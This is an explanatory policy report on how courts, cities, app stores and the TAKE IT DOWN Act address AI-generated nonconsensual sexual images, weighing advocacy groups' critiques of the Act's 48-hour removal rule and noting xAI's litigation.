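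A better objection to company liability is that no safeguard is perfect. Pfefferkorn says that image generators can produce explicit material that nobody asked for. Developers also take a legal risk when they test for the worst failures, because asking a model for child abuse images may be a crime. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues want Congress to protect good-faith testing. CCRI's standard, that *no* user should be able to make these images, does not allow for such failures, and a law built on it could punish a careful company for one clever prompt. A duty to take reasonable precautions would avoid that. xAI would have trouble meeting even this lower standard, since it kept the feature running for about two weeks as public evidence mounted.

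### What courts have decided

Minnesota passed a new law to fill the gap. Since August 1, 2026, the state has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualized images of people without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Companies face fines of up to $500,000 per violation. Because the offense is supplying the tool, the state doesn't have to fit a generated image into older privacy or defamation laws.

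xAI sued, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. The US Justice Department backed it, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota was among the free-speech groups that thought some of the wording went too far. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes the order as accepting that the state had responded directly to its conclusion that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough". But Frank ruled only that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms favored the state. He left the First Amendment question for later, so the ban could still fall.

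The California class action has produced only procedural rulings. On July 30 a judge let the women keep their names secret, finding that their fears of retaliation were reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On September 28 the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). A separate proposed class action makes the more damaging claim that xAI feeds abusive images from Grok back into its training (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If the plaintiff could prove this, xAI could hardly argue that users alone were responsible for Grok's output.

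### Nudify apps in the app stores

Apple and Google review nudify apps, list them, sell them advertising and take a share of what users pay, but they don't generate the images. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group run by the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, investigated the companies' app stores three times in 2026. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, gives the results of the January investigation. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) covers the April one, and the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) covers the October one.

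| Report | What it found | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | Searches turned up 49 apps on Google Play and 46 in Apple's store; about 40% could undress women | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 135 nudify apps open to test accounts for a 13-year-old | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

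For the October report, researchers set up two Apple and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one account in each pair. They searched for 14 terms, from "nudify" to "AI photo editor", downloaded the first 15 apps for each term, and tried them on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. The stores blocked some of the most explicit search terms, but the accounts with parental controls could still download dozens of nudify apps, partly because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

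The table doesn't show a trend, because the method changed each time. The project also counts apps that only put women in bikinis or lingerie, as EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out for the October figure. The $3.9 billion calls for even more caution, because it is everything the 135 apps earned worldwide, and a popular video generator may earn most of its money from harmless clips. Sherman says Apple and Google made this sum, but they get only a cut, typically 15% to 30%.

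Many of the apps have ordinary uses, which makes them harder to police. The October researchers tested face-swap apps by asking them to swap a clothed woman's face with a naked woman's, and a reviewer can't tell from the words "face swap" which apps will do that. The evidence that the stores promoted nudify apps is more damaging to them. In April both stores were running ads for these apps, and when a researcher typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw", a search that led to several nudify apps.

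Apple and Google both say they ban nudify apps. After the January report, Apple removed 27 of the apps and Google removed 31, though Google later reinstated many. Apple blames developers who add the feature after its reviewers approve the app, a practice it calls "bait-and-switch". Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment on its October findings, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules on hidden features. Google said it had suspended the offending apps and restricted related searches.

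Apple's explanation is partly right. In November it removed 19 apps after an investigation uncovered a network built to get past its reviewers, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). But evasion by developers doesn't explain why Apple's own search directed users to these apps. AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026) reports that US senators have since warned Apple and other companies to crack down or face action from Congress.

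### San Francisco's case against Apple and Google

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has gone furthest toward holding the stores liable. In 2024 the city sued the operators of nudify sites, a suit DiResta and Szóka describe as an unfair-practices claim. In July 2026 Chiu turned to the companies that help sell these tools, sending letters that demanded Apple remove eight apps and Google remove five (TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify apps* (2026)).

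InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, sets out the legal theory. California law covers anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the making of nonconsensual deepfake pornography. The city says Apple and Google do so by processing payments for the apps, have probably earned millions of dollars in commissions, and had been on notice for nearly a year.

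Relying on payments is sensible because the store itself collects the money and keeps a share. If the city objected only to the listing of an app, the store could invoke Section 230, because somebody else made the app. The warnings also make it harder for the stores to claim ignorance, at least about apps that researchers had already named. The theory is weaker for an app whose developer hid the feature, and no court has tested it against either company.

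The letters had some effect. Apple told TechCrunch that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts, and *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reported the removals within days. The city had given both companies 28 days to get in touch and warned of civil penalties. That period ended in August, and Sherman's early-December survey of enforcement mentions no lawsuit by the city against either company.

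### CCRI's thin record on app stores

CCRI has said little about app stores. Its 2023 recommendations address platforms, hosts and "related tech companies" but do not name app stores. The campaign against Apple and Google is run mainly by UltraViolet, the feminist group where Sherman is campaign director. In May 2026, UltraViolet (2026) sent state attorneys general a letter from 54 organizations, not including CCRI, asking for legal action against both companies.

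In January, 28 groups had asked Apple and Google to drop Grok and X from their stores. UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026) names only some of the groups, and CCRI is not among those named. CCRI would have had reason to hesitate, since DiResta and Szóka point out that removing the two apps would also cut off a great deal of lawful speech. But CCRI does not seem to have explained its absence from the May letter, and that absence doesn't show that it opposed the letter. Its call for safeguards in "all tools and services" could extend to a store's search box and payment system, though CCRI doesn't appear to have made that argument.

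## What hosting sites should have to remove

A victim who sues the maker of a sexual deepfake, or the company whose AI produced it, still needs hosts to remove the copies already online. Section 230 usually keeps her from using a lawsuit to force them. CCRI has pressed hosts for years to act on their own, and in 2024 it tried to get them to agree on common principles.

### The promises of 2024

That year, CCRI led a working group of companies and victims' advocates with the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV). On September 12, the group announced voluntary principles for combating image-based sexual abuse. The companies that signed included Bumble, Discord, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok.

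The White House announced separate pledges the same day. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, promised to source their AI training data responsibly and keep image-based sexual abuse out of it. All but Common Crawl also promised to test their models for such output and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". The wording lets each company decide when to remove them. Google and the image generator Midjourney did not join the AI pledges, and neither X nor xAI joined either effort.

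It is hard to tell who kept these promises, because they were general and nobody outside the companies could check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing*, an April 2025 article supporting the TAKE IT DOWN Act, cites a CBS investigation that found "a high prevalence" of deepfake images on Facebook. That gives some reason to doubt Meta but doesn't prove it broke its word, since a company can look for such images and still miss many. Either way, a victim who found herself in one couldn't hold Meta to a deadline for removing it.

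### How the 48-hour rule works

The TAKE IT DOWN Act created that deadline. Platforms had a year from its signing to prepare for the removal rule, which works like this:

1. The person in the image, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a written request. It needs a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that she believes in good faith that it was published without consent, and contact details.
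2. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request.
3. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.
4. If the platform fails to do this, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can seek penalties of more than $53,000 per violation.

*Reminder*, a notice from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, points out that agreeing to be filmed does not count as agreeing to publication. A woman whose boyfriend posts a video they made together can therefore use the rule.

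The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers more than social media. American Legal Blogger's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect* (2026) says the law applies to public sites and apps that mainly provide a forum for what users post, and to those that regularly make nonconsensual intimate images available as part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a compliance guide from an association of privacy professionals, says messaging and gaming platforms are probably included.

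A cropped or edited copy may not count as "identical" under the Act. A removal request also applies only to the site that receives it, so someone in Holly Jacobs's position would still have to fill in hundreds of forms. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that the Act gives victims no express right to sue a platform that ignores them. If the FTC doesn't act on a complaint, the Act gives victims no other remedy against the platform.

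### The "poison pill"

Franks was pleased that the Act's criminal part used much of her own language. But in a post quoted in *A “Victory for Survivors” or “Bittersweet News”* (Williams, 2025), she called the removal rule a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than it helped them. In *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025), a podcast recorded before Trump signed the bill, she said she hoped technology groups would ask a court to block the rule.

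Her main complaint is that people can lie in a removal request without consequence. She compares the rule with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that copyright holders use to get pirated material taken down. People who send copyright notices must swear to part of them under penalty of perjury and can be liable for statements they know are false. The user who posted the material can contest its removal with a counter-notice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has none of these provisions.

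Suppose an adult performer uploads a video of herself to a subscription site, and a former boyfriend wants to damage her income. He fills out the site's removal form, claiming to represent her. He types a name as a signature, pastes the link, states that he believes in good faith that the video was posted without her consent, and gives a new email address. The request looks complete even though only the link is genuine.

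The site could ask the performer whether this is true, but it has just 48 hours. If it keeps the video and the request is valid, it risks a penalty of more than $53,000. If it removes a lawful video in good faith, the Act protects it from liability. Few single videos are worth that risk, so the site has good reason to remove it. The Act gives the performer no way to appeal and does not punish her former boyfriend.

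Not every site would act this way. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said on the podcast that companies specializing in lawful sexual images might check requests more carefully, while small general platforms might remove everything. Playboy, a lawful adult publisher, promises in its removal form, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, to act on any "valid request", so the outcome depends on how closely its staff look at a request before calling it valid.

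Franks also thinks false reports would hurt real victims, whose requests would wait in the same queue. This is plausible for a small site with few moderators, but less so for a site that removes whatever is reported without checking it, since that site would remove the real victims' images quickly too.

Copyright law is an awkward model for fixing the problem. The attorneys general's association says platforms tend to remove material without assessing each copyright claim, even though copyright law has the safeguards Franks wants. A counter-notice could also force a victim into a dispute with the man who posted her images. The Regulatory Review suggests that Congress may have left it out to spare victims this. That is a good reason to omit the counter-notice, but it doesn't explain the lack of a penalty for knowingly false reports, which is CCRI's strongest objection. Representative Frank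 Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed an amendment against false reports, which he called a "common sense guardrail", but it was voted down.

### Broader than the crime

The removal rule lacks the criminal part's exceptions for matters of public concern and consensual commercial pornography. A coalition of free-speech and technology groups complained about this in a February 2025 letter quoted in Reason. For example, a newspaper's readers could share a news photograph of guards abusing naked prisoners without committing the new crime, even though the prisoners never agreed to its publication, because it is a matter of public concern. But one of the prisoners, or someone claiming to act for him, could still ask a social network to remove it.

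Some prisoners might have a good moral claim to that. But a moderator would have to decide within two days, under a rule that doesn't require them to consider the public interest.

Franks thinks the removal rule may also be too narrow. It uses the 2022 law's term "intimate visual depiction", which may not cover fakes, so she argued on the podcast that Congress had accidentally left deepfakes out. A court would probably disagree, because the "TD" in TAKE IT DOWN stands for "Technological Deepfakes" and a judge would need a strong reason to conclude that Congress left them out.

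### Distrust of the FTC

CCRI did not trust the FTC to enforce the Act. In a statement quoted in *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed*, it said the agency's chair had promised to punish platforms "on an ideological, as opposed to principled, basis". Trump had already tried to fire the FTC's Democratic commissioners. He had also told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

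Franks finds it suspicious that the Act lets the FTC pursue nonprofits, which are usually outside its jurisdiction, because she can't think of a nonprofit among the worst distributors of these images. In Feiner (2026), *America’s dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, she names Wikipedia as a possible target and worries about educational material for LGBTQ teenagers. She fears the law will be "a paper tiger against the companies that are doing the worst" and a weapon against unpopular ones.

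She also suspects that technology companies supported the Act because they expect nobody to enforce it against them. A simpler explanation is that Meta, Google and others already had systems for removing such images, so the rule required little change from them, and opposing it would have looked bad. Conner adds that Congress had long given the FTC this kind of job because both parties accepted it. That explains why legislators chose the FTC, but it doesn't answer Franks's worry about how the agency behaves now.

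Her last objection is that the rule gives victims false hope. Politicians told them the rule would get their images removed, but she said it "isn't a process that we know how to make work yet". Whether the hope is false depends on what a victim expects. The rule could get an image removed from Instagram in two days and still leave it up on a site abroad that doesn't comply with American law.

### Victims who could not wait

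More than 100 organizations endorsed the Act, and many saw the removal rule as its most useful part. NNEDV's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* argues that every delay makes the harm worse, because a victim can lose her job or housing, or be in physical danger, while she asks one platform after another for help. NNEDV, which had led the 2024 working group with CCRI, names CCRI as a fellow advocate of "swift and reliable mechanisms for takedown". Both groups thought hosts should have to act, but they disagreed about this mechanism.

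A removal request also suits victims who don't want a trial. Conner said some of them "just want it down", and a form doesn't require a lawyer, a police report or the name of whoever posted the image. He expected the rule to do some good on the small sites that Franks considers the worst offenders. States often have trouble taking action against platforms based elsewhere, while the FTC has authority across the country.

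Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, answered the critics from her own experience. She told Williams that in deciding whether to support the bill, she remembered the morning she found deepfakes of herself and how nauseous she had felt. "They couldn't wait another moment, and neither could I," she said of the young women now facing the same abuse.

Franks says members of Congress had introduced narrower bills almost every year since 2016, and none became law. Anyone who rejected this one to get a better version might have waited years more. That was a reason to vote for a flawed bill, but it doesn't justify leaving out a penalty for knowingly false reports, which would not have delayed honest requests.

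### Where CCRI and the EFF part ways

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, made several of the same objections. EFF said the removal rule covered much more than the Act's definition of the crime, had no protection against bad-faith requests, and could help Trump censor critics. It also expected platforms to use automated filters, which often flag lawful material, and emphasized this problem more than Franks did.

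EFF and CCRI wanted different things instead. EFF preferred to build on existing laws and called the removal system "unneeded". It signed the February 2025 letter with CDT and ten other groups, but CCRI is not on EFF's list of signers. CCRI welcomed the new federal crime and objected mainly to what Congress had attached to it. CDT was in between. Its representative on the podcast, Becca Branum, called a removal tool "extraordinarily powerful" for victims and regretted that CDT could not support this one because of how it was drafted.

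Franks and the EFF disagree most about Section 230. Franks said she would rather have "real Section 230 reform" than rules about removal deadlines and types of image, because reform would make hosts answer for how they run their businesses. The EFF has long defended Section 230 as a protection for users' speech.

Franks's preference conflicts with her criticism of the removal rule, since a host that victims could sue would also find it safer to delete a doubtful image than to defend it. Lawsuits do have advantages over the 48-hour rule, because a victim has to prove her case, a judge hears both sides, and no political appointee chooses the targets. A reform limited to reckless hosts would also protect those that take reasonable care. But it would only reduce the pressure to remove too much, and it would be slower for a victim who wants an image removed within days.

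### Since May 2026

The quick court order that Franks had hoped for did not come in time, and the removal rule took effect on schedule on May 19, 2026. Before the deadline, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including all six working group signatories named above. On May 20, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In late September, the agency was still inviting complaints through a dedicated site (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

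None of this shows whether the FTC will enforce the rule fairly. Ferguson's 15 letters included one to X but none to the foundation that runs Wikipedia, the reverse of the pattern Franks fears. But letters take the agency little effort to send, so whom it fines will be better evidence of whether it is being fair.

Her prediction about false reports is even harder to check. To test it, someone would need to know how many requests each platform received, how many images it removed, and how many of those were lawful. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish these numbers. Researchers could once study copyright removals through Lumen, a public database of takedown notices, but DiResta said on the podcast that X stopped contributing after an article drew on it. Meta told Feiner that it had complied with the new rule for several months before the deadline, but that doesn't show how often it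 removed images it shouldn't have. Testing the supporters' claim that the rule gets abusive images down faster would require the same figures.

### Seizing the whole site

The 48-hour rule does little against a site that exists to publish sexual deepfakes. The site's operators already know that the people shown didn't consent, and a victim would have to report every video to the people selling it.

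On September 14, 2026, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized the domain names of 12 deepfake porn sites. The sites depicted about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life, including actors, politicians and athletes (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The case began with one victim's complaint (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026), so a single report helped about 1,200 people, whereas a removal request covers only one image and its identical copies. The seizure also required a court order from a judge, a safeguard the removal rule lacks.

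But losing a domain name doesn't delete the videos, and the operators can reopen at a new address. Bragg's office says it will watch for this, and he conceded that many more sites remain. Nobody had been charged when he announced the seizures, and the state offense behind them is a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year in jail. Bragg called the people who host the content "a very consequential place" to start.

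If he charges them, they could invoke Section 230, but not for fakes they made themselves. His office alleges that people under investigation both made videos and sold them through the sites. Federal prosecutors don't face the Section 230 defense. The Justice Department also seized deepfake sites in June, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported.
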